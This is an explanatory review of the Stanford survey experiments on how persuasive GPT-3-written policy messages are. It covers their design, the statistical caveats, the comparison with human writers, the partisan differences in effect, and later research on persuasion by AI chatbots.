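# The Stanford experiments on AI-written policy messages and political persuasion

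## How the experiments were run

In November and December 2022, researchers at Stanford University ran three online survey experiments with 4,829 participants. They tested whether short texts written by a large language model (LLM) could change Americans' views on public policy. An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the policies included a ban on smoking in public places, an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. People who read an AI message became slightly more favourable to the policy, by about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) reported the results in "LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues", published in *Nature Communications*.

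### The question in 2022

Earlier research on political persuasion gave little reason to expect large effects. Messages written by people usually have small effects in experiments, and campaigns' attempts to persuade voters typically have small effects or none. Americans also hold many of their political views firmly. But an LLM draws on a vast body of writing and might pick out the strongest evidence and reasoning more systematically than a person would. Bai and colleagues found both possibilities plausible and did not predict whether AI or human messages would do better.

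Their claim that no research had yet tested whether reading LLM-written messages could shift people's policy views is also too strong. In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) had shown people foreign policy news stories written by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Readers mostly could not tell the AI stories from human ones, but the stories did little to change their policy views. A year later, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, described a different result with GPT-3. Survey respondents read five short messages about sanctions on China, and the share opposed to sanctions doubled. People had picked those messages out of GPT-3's output, though, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The Stanford team tested AI text that nobody had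 picked, compared it with human-written messages on the same policies, and chose domestic issues on which many Americans already had a side.

### The researchers and the dates

Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist, directs the lab that did the work. In 2022 it was called the Polarization and Social Change Lab and studied what unites and divides Americans. It is now the Politics and Social Change Lab and has a broader focus, which Willer's website describes as democracy and political change. Hui Bai, the first author, was a postdoctoral researcher there. The other authors are former Stanford sociology graduate student Jan Voelkel, Shane Muldowney, and Stanford psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt.

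The team generated the AI messages for Study 1 on 26 October 2022 and preregistered the study on 14 November, publicly fixing their questions and analysis before collecting the data. (The paper's discussion section dates these messages to 3 December, which can only be right for Study 2.) They preregistered Study 2 on 5 December and Study 3 on 24 December. Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, announced the findings on 27 February 2023 in *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion*. By then Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2023) had posted *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues* as a preprint, a paper that has not yet gone through peer review. The preprint reported a total sample of 4,836, seven more than the published version. Nature Communications published the paper on 1 July 2025, two and a half years after the fieldwork.

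### One participant's path through Study 2

Participants in Study 2 signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read a short explanation of an assault weapons ban and answered five questions about it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of the five answers was the participant's policy support, the main measure in all three studies. Participants then answered some demographic questions and a question that checked whether they were paying attention.

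The survey software then assigns the participant at random to one of four conditions:

- an AI message in favour of the ban;
- a message in favour of the ban by a lay writer, meaning an ordinary person whom the team recruited online;
- a human-selected AI message, which another person had picked as the most persuasive of five (the paper calls this condition Human-in-the-Loop);
- a text that has nothing to do with guns, for example on the history of skiing. The people who read these texts form the control group.

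The participant reads one text and answers the same five questions again. Some further questions ask for opinions of the policy and of the message's author, including a guess at who or what wrote it. Until then nobody has raised the matter of authorship: readers did not know the source of the message, as Willer explained to Walsh (2025) for *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*

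The researchers questioned participants before the message as well as after it because people's starting views differ widely. One reader may begin at 10 and another at 90, and a message that moves each of them by 3 points would be hard to detect from the final scores alone. The control group is needed because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has persuaded them. If scores rise from 50 to 54 among message readers and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the message accounts for 3 of the 4 points.

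Most survey experiments measure opinion only once, at the end. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston attribute this to a fear that asking beforehand will change the results. They compared the designs across six studies and found that asking beforehand as well gave much greater precision with "little to no bias", in the words of their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*. For *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults. They confirmed the gain in precision but found slightly smaller effects when participants answered twice. If the same holds for the Stanford experiments, their results understate persuasion a little.

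### From answers to effects

The researchers combined the two measurements in a regression, a standard method for estimating how one quantity depends on several others. For Studies 1 and 2 it has this form:

*support after = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × Human + b₃ × Selected + c × support before + error*

Each of the three condition terms equals 1 for a participant in that condition and 0 for everyone else. So b₁ is the gap, in points, between people who read an AI message and control readers who started from the same level of support. To compare AI with human messages directly, the team dropped the control group and reran the regression with the human condition as the baseline. They also repeated the analysis using each person's simple change in support and got very similar results.

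Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. An estimate of 3 points with an interval from 1 to 5 is called statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. If the interval ran from −1 to 7, the data would also be reasonably compatible with no effect. Larger samples give narrower intervals, which makes smaller effects detectable. Study 1 had a 95% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.85 points, Study 2 one of 1.87 points, and Study 3 one of 1.23 points.

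A regression can also include an interaction effect, which measures how much a message's effect differs between kinds of reader, such as Democrats and Republicans. The Stanford team's analyses of this kind were exploratory, meaning the team did not choose them in advance. Exploratory results are weaker evidence than preregistered ones because a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find some difference by chance.

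### The messages

The team used the OpenAI model text-davinci-002, which they call GPT-3, for Study 1 and its successor text-davinci-003, or GPT-3.5, for Studies 2 and 3. In Study 2 they asked the model to do its best to persuade a reader, in about 250 words, of the idea "We should enforce an assault weapon ban." They changed only the idea for the other policies, and in Study 1 they asked for 200 words. They gave the model no information about the reader, no examples and no advice on persuasion.

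The researchers generated 50 AI messages for the smoking ban and 50 for the assault weapons ban, so the result does not depend on one unusually strong or weak message. Each participant in the AI condition read one of the 50, chosen at random. Each message had roughly six readers in Study 1 and ten in Study 2.

Lay writers produced another 50 messages for each of the two policies, following the same instruction. Writers had to support the policy they argued for, with a support score of at least 60. The team told them that a future participant would read their message and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive one. The human messages were shorter than the AI messages, averaging 158 words against 189 in Study 1 and 242 against 285 in Study 2.

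Bai and colleagues also compared the style of all 200 texts, using software that counts types of words. The AI messages had more long words and a slightly higher reading level. Lay writers used "I" and similar words about once in every 150 words, while the models almost never did and used "we" instead. Lay writers also used more than twice as many negations as the models.

For the human-selected condition, each study had 300 people read five AI messages, drawn at random from the 50, and choose the one they thought most likely to persuade. These people also had to rate their support for the policy at 60 or above. Nobody edited the messages or asked the model for new ones.

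### The three samples

Study 3 covered a wider range of policies but dropped the comparison with human-written messages. Each participant answered questions on one of four policies, again chosen at random, and then read either one of 15 AI messages on that policy or a control text.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration |
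| Conditions | AI, human, human-selected AI, control | AI, human, human-selected AI, control | AI, control |
| Recruitment | Convenience sample | Balanced by party | Matched to the US population on gender, race and age |
| People who answered the advertisement | 2,096 | 3,541 | 1,795 |
| Final sample | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Democrats | 551 | 780 | 809 |
| Republicans | 219 | 760 | 333 |
| Independents, others and unknown | 433 | 476 | 468 |

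In the discussion section, the authors describe their samples as representative of the US population on gender, race and age. According to their description of recruitment, this is true only of Study 3, which still had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Only Study 2 had about equal numbers of each. An unbalanced sample doesn't bias the comparison between conditions, because participants were randomly assigned to what they read, but it does affect how far the average result applies to the country as a whole.

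### What the design leaves out

The researchers asked only for messages in favour of a policy. No participant read a case against a smoking ban or a carbon tax, so the experiments did not measure how well the models could lower support. Because Democrats tend to favour these policies, it is also hard to separate the effect of the reader's party from the effect of the argument's direction.

In Studies 1 and 2, the team also excluded anyone whose support was already above 95, because a person who starts at 97 can rise by at most 3 points, and including many such people would pull the average effect towards zero. A real campaign would reach them too, so its average effect on this scale would be lower than in the experiments. There was no matching cut-off at the bottom, so firm opponents stayed in. The upper cut-off probably removed many people, since Studies 1 and 2 kept about 57% of those who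 answered the advertisement, while Study 3, which had no such cut-off, kept 90%. The team applied it before assigning anyone to a condition, so it cannot have biased the comparison between conditions.

The most serious gap is that the team did not follow up with participants later. Participants gave their second set of answers straight after reading, so the data would look the same whether a 3-point shift lasted until an election or faded within hours. The setting also favored the message, because participants were paid to read it and no opponent answered it. The message was a fixed text, so participants could not argue with it as they could with a chatbot.

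### Did participants guess what the researchers wanted?

Participants who answer questions about an assault weapons ban, read an essay in favour of one and then answer the same questions again can probably work out what the study is about. Some may then report more support to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. This would look just like persuasion in the results, because the control group reads a text about skiing and gets no such hint.

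Bai and colleagues reply that demand effects do not usually occur in online survey experiments. They rely on *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), in which Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even participants offered money for answers that fitted the researchers' expectations did not consistently give them. The work of Jordan and colleagues also supports the reply. If participants were adjusting their answers to please researchers, asking them twice should enlarge the effects, but it slightly shrank them.

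The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) features Sood's argument that participants may fail to act on hints because they aren't reading closely, which is a less comforting explanation for the missing demand effects. The Stanford team removed people who failed an attention check, so the remaining participants may have been better than average at noticing a hint.

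In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated limits on demand effects in 11 standard economics tasks by deliberately signalling to participants what the researchers wanted. The limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), and the economists judged typical demand effects "probably modest". But if answers on the policy scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, that limit would be just over 3 points, about as large as the effects the Stanford team found. The true figure in an ordinary survey is likely to be well below the limit, because researchers don't normally signal what they want on purpose.

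The authors claim only that demand effects alone are unlikely to explain their findings, and the evidence supports that claim. They add that if demand effects were the main cause, the results would still apply best to settings where the source's views are equally plain, such as campaign advertisements. The comparison between AI and human messages is more reliable than the comparison with the control group, because both kinds of text argued for the same policy and gave readers much the same hint about what the researchers expected.

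## Whether the AI messages were as persuasive as human ones

AI and human messages raised support by similar amounts. On the smoking ban, people who read an AI message finished 3.62 points above the control group, compared with 3.36 points for people who read a lay writer's message. On the assault weapons ban, the differences were 1.81 points for AI messages and 2.35 points for human ones. The table gives Bai and colleagues' published estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

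| Points above the control group | AI | Human | Human-selected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban (Study 1) | 3.62 [1.92, 5.32] | 3.36 [1.67, 5.05] | 5.04 [3.26, 6.82] |
| Assault weapons ban (Study 2) | 1.81 [0.69, 2.93] | 2.35 [1.23, 3.47] | 2.35 [1.23, 3.46] |
| Four other policies, pooled (Study 3) | 3.15 [2.31, 3.99] | – | – |

None of the intervals includes zero. The paper reports separate results for the four Study 3 policies only in its supplement. Stanford HAI's 2023 announcement listed the carbon tax, the child tax credit and parental leave among the policies on which readers became significantly more supportive. It did not list automatic voter registration, presumably because the effect was not statistically significant. That would be weak evidence that the messages on this policy failed to persuade, because each policy had only about 400 participants. The interval for one policy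 would be roughly twice as wide as the pooled one, so an effect below about 1.7 points could not be distinguished from zero.

### The case for parity

In the direct comparison, AI messages were 0.26 points more persuasive than human ones on the smoking ban and 0.52 points less persuasive on the assault weapons ban. Neither difference is statistically significant. The two kinds of message also had similar effects on readers' opinions of the policies. In Studies 1 and 2 combined, AI messages made the policies seem 2.91 points smarter and 3.11 points more ethical than they seemed to the control group, compared with 2.80 and 3.15 points for human messages.

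A small or noisy study can miss a real difference, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factors were 24.57 for the smoking ban and 22.74 for the weapons ban. Taken at face value, this means the data were more than 22 times as probable if AI and human messages were equally persuasive as if they were not.

But a Bayes factor depends on the size of the difference predicted by the alternative hypothesis. The value for the weapons ban is close to the result of a common approximation, √n × e^(−t²/2), where n is the number of people compared (about 1,000) and t is the difference divided by its standard error (−0.84). If the team used that approximation, they tested equality against a hypothesis under which a 20-point gap between AI and human messages would be unremarkable. That made equality easy to favor, because no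 condition in these experiments moved average support by more than about 5 points. Against an alternative that predicts gaps of around 2 points, the same data give Bayes factors of only about 2.3 and 2.5, which is weak evidence for equality.

The confidence interval for the difference between AI and human messages runs from −1.60 to 2.12 points on the smoking ban and from −1.74 to 0.70 on the weapons ban, where positive values favour AI. These ranges allow for AI messages having anywhere from about a quarter of the effect of human ones, at the low end for the weapons ban, to well over 1.5 times the effect, at the high end for the smoking ban. An average of the two studies, weighted by precision, gives a human lead of about 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.3 points in the humans' favour to 0.7 in the AI's. A large gap is therefore unlikely, but a 1-point human lead is still possible, and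 that would matter because the effects themselves are only 2 or 3 points.

The comparison was also narrow, since it covered two policies and compared the models only with lay writers. The AI messages were nearly a fifth longer, even though the human writers had to produce at least 125 words in Study 1 and 200 in Study 2. The extra length may have made the AI messages more persuasive, or readers may have skimmed it. The experiments did not vary length separately, so they can't show which.

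Some public descriptions overstate the result. Stanford HAI's announcement called the AI messages "at least as persuasive as human-generated messages across all topics", but the researchers collected human messages on only two of the six topics, and on one of those the estimated effect of the human messages was larger. The 2023 preprint was more careful, claiming parity with lay humans "overall". Willer later told Walsh that the team had found parity "quite consistently, across a range of policy issues", though the comparison with human messages covered only two issues.

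### Messages that people had picked

The human-selected AI messages had the largest effect of any condition on the smoking ban, 5.04 points. Their effect was larger than that of the unselected AI messages by 1.45 points on the smoking ban and 0.52 points on the weapons ban. Neither difference is significant alone. The combined advantage is 0.94 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88, which just includes zero.

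The same interval reaches almost 2 points, so this result does not show that selection has no effect. Selection probably helps a little. There is some reason to doubt that it helps much, because other research cited by Bai and colleagues suggests that laypeople are poor at forecasting which political appeals will persuade. The selected messages were 0.56 points ahead of the lay writers' messages, with an interval from −0.94 to 2.06.

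Of the three conditions, this is arguably the most realistic test of what a campaign could do with such a model. A campaign is unlikely to send out the model's first draft unread, and choosing one draft from five takes a few minutes. But the comparison between AI and people is less fair in this condition, because nobody screened the lay writers' messages in the same way.

### How readers saw the authors

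Few participants recognised the AI text. In Study 2, participants chose the likely author of their message from a list that included "An artificial intelligence program". Of those who read AI messages, 94.4% chose some kind of human author or "other", as did 94.7% of those who read human messages. ChatGPT had been public for a few weeks at most, and most people had little reason to expect AI-written essays in a survey.

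Readers nevertheless formed different impressions of the two kinds of author. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI authors 3.6 points better informed, 3.5 points more logical and 7.3 points less angry. They rated lay writers 9.4 points higher for storytelling. Readers also found the AI authors slightly smarter and less unique, but those two differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing twelve qualities. They found no significant difference in how warm, moral, creative or authentic the authors seemed.

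The results from the word-counting software only partly matched readers' judgments. The software scored the AI texts much higher for analytic language (83 against 59), which fits the readers' impression that they were more logical. It also scored them far lower for authenticity (7 against 30), a measure based on word choices that tend to go with personal, unguarded speech, but readers' judgments did not show the same gap. Readers found the lay writers angrier, but the software detected no significant difference in overall emotional tone.

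Bai and colleagues then asked whether these impressions could explain the persuasion. They used mediation analysis, which first estimates how much the type of message changes an impression, such as how factual the author seems. It then estimates how closely that impression is associated with support for the policy among people who read the same type of message. Multiplying the two estimates gives an "indirect effect". By this calculation, seeming more factual increased the AI messages' effect by 0.40 points, seeming more logical by 0.38 and seeming less angry by 0.28. Seeming less unique reduced it by 0.60 points and seeming less original by 0.72. This suggests that the AI and human messages were similarly persuasive for different reasons.

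Random assignment supports a causal claim only about the first step. The experiments did not randomly assign how logical readers found an author, so the second step is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way. Participants rated the author after reporting their new level of support, and someone whom the message had just persuaded may well credit its author with good reasoning. A general sympathy for gun control could also raise both the rating and the support. The five impressions overlap, so their indirect effects can't simply be added up. One of them, uniqueness, depends on a difference that was not clearly significant after correction for multiple tests.

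The researchers advise caution here, but Walsh's article reports that participants attributed the power of human appeals to narrative and personal experience. The researchers had asked participants what the author was like, not what had changed their minds. A proper test would vary a quality such as personal experience, for instance by giving some readers an argument with a personal story and others the same argument without one.

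### Does parity hold elsewhere?

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven papers with 17,422 participants. On average, the AI persuaders were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a lead of half a point, with an interval from 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead.

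This agrees with the Stanford result but adds less support than it seems to, partly because two of the 12 comparisons are the Stanford ones. The rest include vaccination messages, propaganda, a quiz and live debates. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, so an average near zero can conceal settings where AI is more persuasive than humans and others where it is less. The type of AI model, the topic and the format (a single message or a conversation) did not significantly explain the variation when tested separately. In a statistical model combining all three, conversations were more persuasive than single messages, but GPT-3 was also more persuasive than GPT-4. With so many factors and only 12 data points, the simplest explanation is overfitting, a risk Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge.

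### Better models and better writers

The Stanford experiments compared early models with amateur writers, so both sides were fairly weak by later standards. Bai and colleagues suggested that experts might still outperform AI, "at least at present", and expected newer models to do about as well as the ones tested.

The researchers' evidence on newer models was indirect. In November 2023, they gave GPT-4 the smoking-ban instruction from Study 1 and found its messages very similar in language to GPT-3's. They concluded that the effects would probably persist with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. This inference is weak because the AI and human texts in their own experiments differed clearly in style yet persuaded people about equally, so similar style is poor evidence of similar persuasiveness. A direct test would measure how GPT-4's messages affect people who read them.

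In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested AI messages against messages from professional political consultants. Their 4,955 American participants read messages for or against three propositions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good answer to illegal immigration. When GPT-4 was not assigned a role, it was more persuasive than the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a proposition and by 2.4 when arguing against.

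The expert consultants did not do better than GPT-4, but GPT-4's whole advantage came from right-leaning messages. It led by 6.3 points on messages against vaccine mandates, 4.1 on messages claiming that elections are rigged and 3.4 on messages in favour of deportations, though the last lead is not significant after correction for multiple tests. On left-leaning messages about the same issues, GPT-4 and the consultants were within 1.5 points of each other. Because the lead was confined to one side of politics, it may be due as much to these particular consultants as to GPT-4. The comparison between plain GPT-4 and the consultants was also not preregistered. The results are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could match professionals at writing short messages, but weaker evidence that it was generally better.

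*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in the spring of 2024. Each participant in the treatment groups read one message of 150 to 250 words on one of ten policy issues. No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages human researchers had written. An average-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. The leading models in the test, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is a small fraction of their size.

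The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times larger than the leading ones would gain less than 1 point. A possible reason is that much of the improvement came from completing the basic task, which was to write coherent text that stays on topic and argues for the assigned side. The smallest models often failed at this, while the leading ones already got the maximum score. These results support the Stanford authors' prediction better than their own comparison of writing styles did, at least for static messages. However, the results concern model size, and newer models also differ in how companies train them after the initial stage.

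By contrast, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that texts GPT-4 had tailored to each reader shifted attitudes no more than a neutral text did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). With 835 participants divided among five conditions, the study could have missed an effect as small as the one on the assault weapons ban. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every fluent AI text will persuade.

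### From messages to conversations

The evidence that newer models are more persuasive than people comes mostly from chatbots. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the first, in August 2025, some participants chatted with one of four leading models and others watched a 30–60 second video of a human advocate. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower rate that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5.

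On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. This comparison is less secure because Chen and colleagues took the human figure from an earlier study, adjusting it for differences between the samples, after a technical fault left their own video blank. Their second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not compare them with human messages.

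These figures aren't directly comparable to the Stanford ones. They measure how many people end up on the persuader's side, whereas the Stanford team measured average movement along a scale. More importantly, the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. Comparing the chatbots with the advertisement is useful for a campaign deciding between a chatbot and a video, but it doesn't show whether a 2025 model writes a better 250-word essay than a person.

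The back-and-forth itself may not make the difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The quantity of argument is a more likely explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders hold live text conversations about a British policy issue. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. But the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

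When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with 76,977 participants, supports the emphasis on information, although Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to rely on facts.

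The Stanford experiments gave the AI little opportunity to benefit from writing more than a person could. The lay writers had as long as they needed, and both sides produced a few hundred words. Although the AI and human messages were about equally persuasive under those conditions, AI could still have a large advantage where it can write several times as much as a person and the reader is willing to keep reading.

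## Whether the messages moved people on the other side

Americans divide sharply by party over an assault weapons ban, and the AI messages raised average support for one by 1.81 points. This average doesn't show whether Republicans who oppose gun control changed their minds, because Democrats and independents could have accounted for the whole increase. The preregistered analyses by Bai and colleagues show that AI text can shift average opinion on a polarized policy. The team has only exploratory results on whether it shifts people whose party opposes the policy, and these suggest that strong opponents moved little.

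### Party and prior support

The researchers pooled Studies 1 and 2 and used a seven-step question to place participants on a scale from 0 (strong Democrat) to 1 (strong Republican). They estimated how much the effect of each kind of message, compared with the control text, changed from strong Democrats to strong Republicans. They also ran this analysis with participants' support for the policy before reading. The table gives both sets of interaction effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

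| | Change in effect from strong Democrat to strong Republican | Change in effect per extra point of prior support |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages | −5.16 [−8.16, −2.16] | 0.05 [0.02, 0.08] |
| Human messages | −3.93 [−6.95, −0.90] | 0.00 [−0.03, 0.03] |
| Human-selected AI messages | −2.42 [−5.48, 0.65] | 0.01 [−0.02, 0.04] |

AI and human messages were both less persuasive to readers who were more Republican. The gap between −5.16 and −3.93 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the weaker effect doesn't look specific to AI writing. The figure for human-selected messages is not statistically significant, but its interval includes both other estimates, so the data don't show that selection made the messages more persuasive to Republicans.

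These numbers are slopes, and the paper's main text gives no separate effect for Republicans. As an illustration, suppose AI messages raised support by 2.5 points among people exactly in the middle of the party scale, and the effect changes along a straight line. Strong Democrats would then move by about 5.1 points (2.5 + 2.58), strong Republicans by about zero (2.5 − 2.58), and people who only lean Republican by 1.6 points. Given the uncertainty in the slope alone, the effect on strong Republicans could be anywhere from −1.6 to 1.4 points, so a small gain and a small backlash are both possible. The effect also may not follow a straight line. It could be much the same for most readers and drop off only among the strongest Republicans.

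The AI messages had a larger effect on readers who already supported the policy. A reader who started at 80 would gain about 3 points more than one who started at 20, although people near the top of the scale have less room to rise. The human-written messages showed no such pattern. It is doubtful that the difference comes from how the models write, because the human-selected messages came from the same sets of 50 AI texts and their effect hardly varied with prior support. Selection might have removed the pattern, but that would be odd, because the people who chose the messages all supported the policy and had no obvious reason to avoid ones that appeal to supporters.

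### The inference about polarization

Walsh reports that the AI messages had their strongest effects on people who already agreed with them, which suggests to Willer that such messages could increase polarization. A message that strengthens supporters' agreement but doesn't change opponents' views widens the gap between the two groups. In the illustration above, the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grows by about 5 points.

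The experiments didn't show opponents of a smoking ban or a weapons ban any messages that agreed with them, so there is no evidence on whether AI text would harden their opposition. It may well do so, but that prediction assumes that conservative messages affect conservatives the way liberal messages affect liberals. The effect of human-written messages also varied with party almost as much as the effect of AI-written ones. If these differences are real, AI would mostly add to the polarization that ordinary political writing already causes.

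### Why Republicans may have moved less

One possible reason is partisan resistance. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people interpret evidence to favour a conclusion they already want. A Republican who sees gun control as the other party's cause might look for flaws in an essay that a Democrat would accept. But a smaller response does not prove this, because rational and motivated learning often look alike, as Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Someone who has already heard many good arguments against a ban may reasonably give less weight to one more argument for it.

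The messages may also have suited Democrats better than Republicans. Democrats tend to favour all six policies, and no message argued for a conservative position. The model had no information about its readers and the lay writers were supporters, so both were likely to produce reasons that supporters find convincing. Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg had earlier found that political arguments persuade opponents more when they appeal to the opponents' own moral values. For example, arguing that the weapons ban would protect police officers might have persuaded more Republicans than a general appeal to reduce gun violence.

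The response scale could help make opponents look less persuadable than they are. *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book draft (Coppock 2021), warns that measured effects can differ between groups even when the underlying effects are equal. A firm opponent of a weapons ban might become slightly less hostile to it and still answer 0, so the scale would miss the change. The Stanford samples included such people.

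Chance is a weak explanation for the party slope of the AI messages. If there were no real slope, a result that extreme would occur less than once in a thousand times, and it would remain significant after a strict correction for 50 tests. The slope for human messages would lose significance after a correction for five tests. Pooling the two studies could exaggerate the slopes a little, because the smoking-ban study had larger effects and more Democrats, but the samples did not differ enough in partisanship for this to explain most of a 5-point slope. The pooled analysis left out Study 3, whose four other policies would have provided a useful check.

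### Coppock's case for parallel persuasion

The political scientist Alexander Coppock gives a reason to be cautious about the Stanford pattern. His thesis is that an argument shifts opposing groups in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. An argument for immigration slightly raises support among both people who oppose immigration and people who favour it, and an argument against it slightly lowers support among both. The gap between the two groups therefore stays about the same.

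Coppock draws on 23 survey experiments about policy topics including gun control, the minimum wage and free trade. He argues that earlier findings of backlash, in which people hold a view more strongly after reading evidence against it, came from weak research designs and disappeared when he and others improved the designs.

If persuasion were exactly parallel, the interaction effects in the Stanford data would be close to zero. The intervals for the AI and human messages exclude zero, so the results conflict with the claim that everyone moves by similar amounts. Everyone may still move in the same direction, since the estimate for strong Republicans in the worked example is about zero rather than clearly negative. Coppock also allows for exceptions and calls a version of the thesis without them "obviously far too broad". Because the thesis draws on two dozen experiments, one exploratory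 analysis of two policies is a reason to look for exceptions but not to abandon it.

Even if persuasion is parallel, AI messages could still polarize people, as Willer fears. Coppock suspects that groups disagree partly because they encounter different information. If Democrats mostly read liberal messages and Republicans mostly read conservative ones, their views could move further apart even though the same message would move both groups equally. The polarizing effect of AI messages would then depend on who receives them, and the Stanford team assigned messages at random.

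### Arguing against people's starting views

Later experiments tested more directly whether AI could persuade opponents. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on how far teachers should bring political views into schools. They recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4 gave liberal arguments to participants whose answers on the issue were conservative, and vice versa.

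Participants moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing position, compared with control groups. The one exception, with no significant effect, was a conversation on immigration in which the AI asked people to explore their own reasons for change. A single generic message, the closest match to the Stanford format, also moved people. This is good evidence that static AI text can move opponents on divisive issues.

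The experiments provide weaker evidence on whether one side resists persuasion more than the other. Among readers of the generic message, only 80 people had started with liberal views on immigration and 49 with liberal views on education. No one with a clear starting view read a message that agreed with it, so the experiments can't show whether supporters would have moved further. Moving closer on policy also did not reliably make people think better of their opponents. People who read a message on immigration moved closer to their opponents' position but did not come to see those opponents as more reasonable or more deserving of respect.

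In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change something harder to shift, people's preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a short conversation with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump, on a 100-point scale, than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one.

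The conversations mainly moved people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that when the conversation focused on policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

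This is roughly the opposite of the Stanford pattern, but part of the difference may come from how opinions were measured. A Trump supporter who starts at the end of the scale can move only towards Harris. The US experiment also had no neutral conversation for comparison, so the figures for each side are before-and-after changes, which can include some drift back from extreme answers. Comparing the two chatbots with each other avoids that problem, and in that comparison the choice of chatbot mattered slightly more for people who started closer to Trump. So this experiment gives no sign that Trump supporters were harder to persuade in general.

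Small shifts may also have little effect on how people vote. In the journal's peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing, and asked how many people had switched sides. Lin and colleagues found that the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after the pro-Trump one. Those gains include people who had previously been undecided or unwilling to vote, so they don't measure how many switched from the other candidate.

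The team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs had a better design for this question, because it included control conversations for people with firm views. The researchers sorted participants by their starting support:

- Strong opponents, who began below 20, ended 14.8 points higher after a conversation with a chatbot in favour of the measure than after a control conversation (interval 6.0 to 23.7).
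- Strong supporters, who began above 80, ended 5.6 points lower after a conversation with a chatbot against it (2.3 to 8.9).
- Among everyone in between, the chatbots for and against the measure left people 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5).

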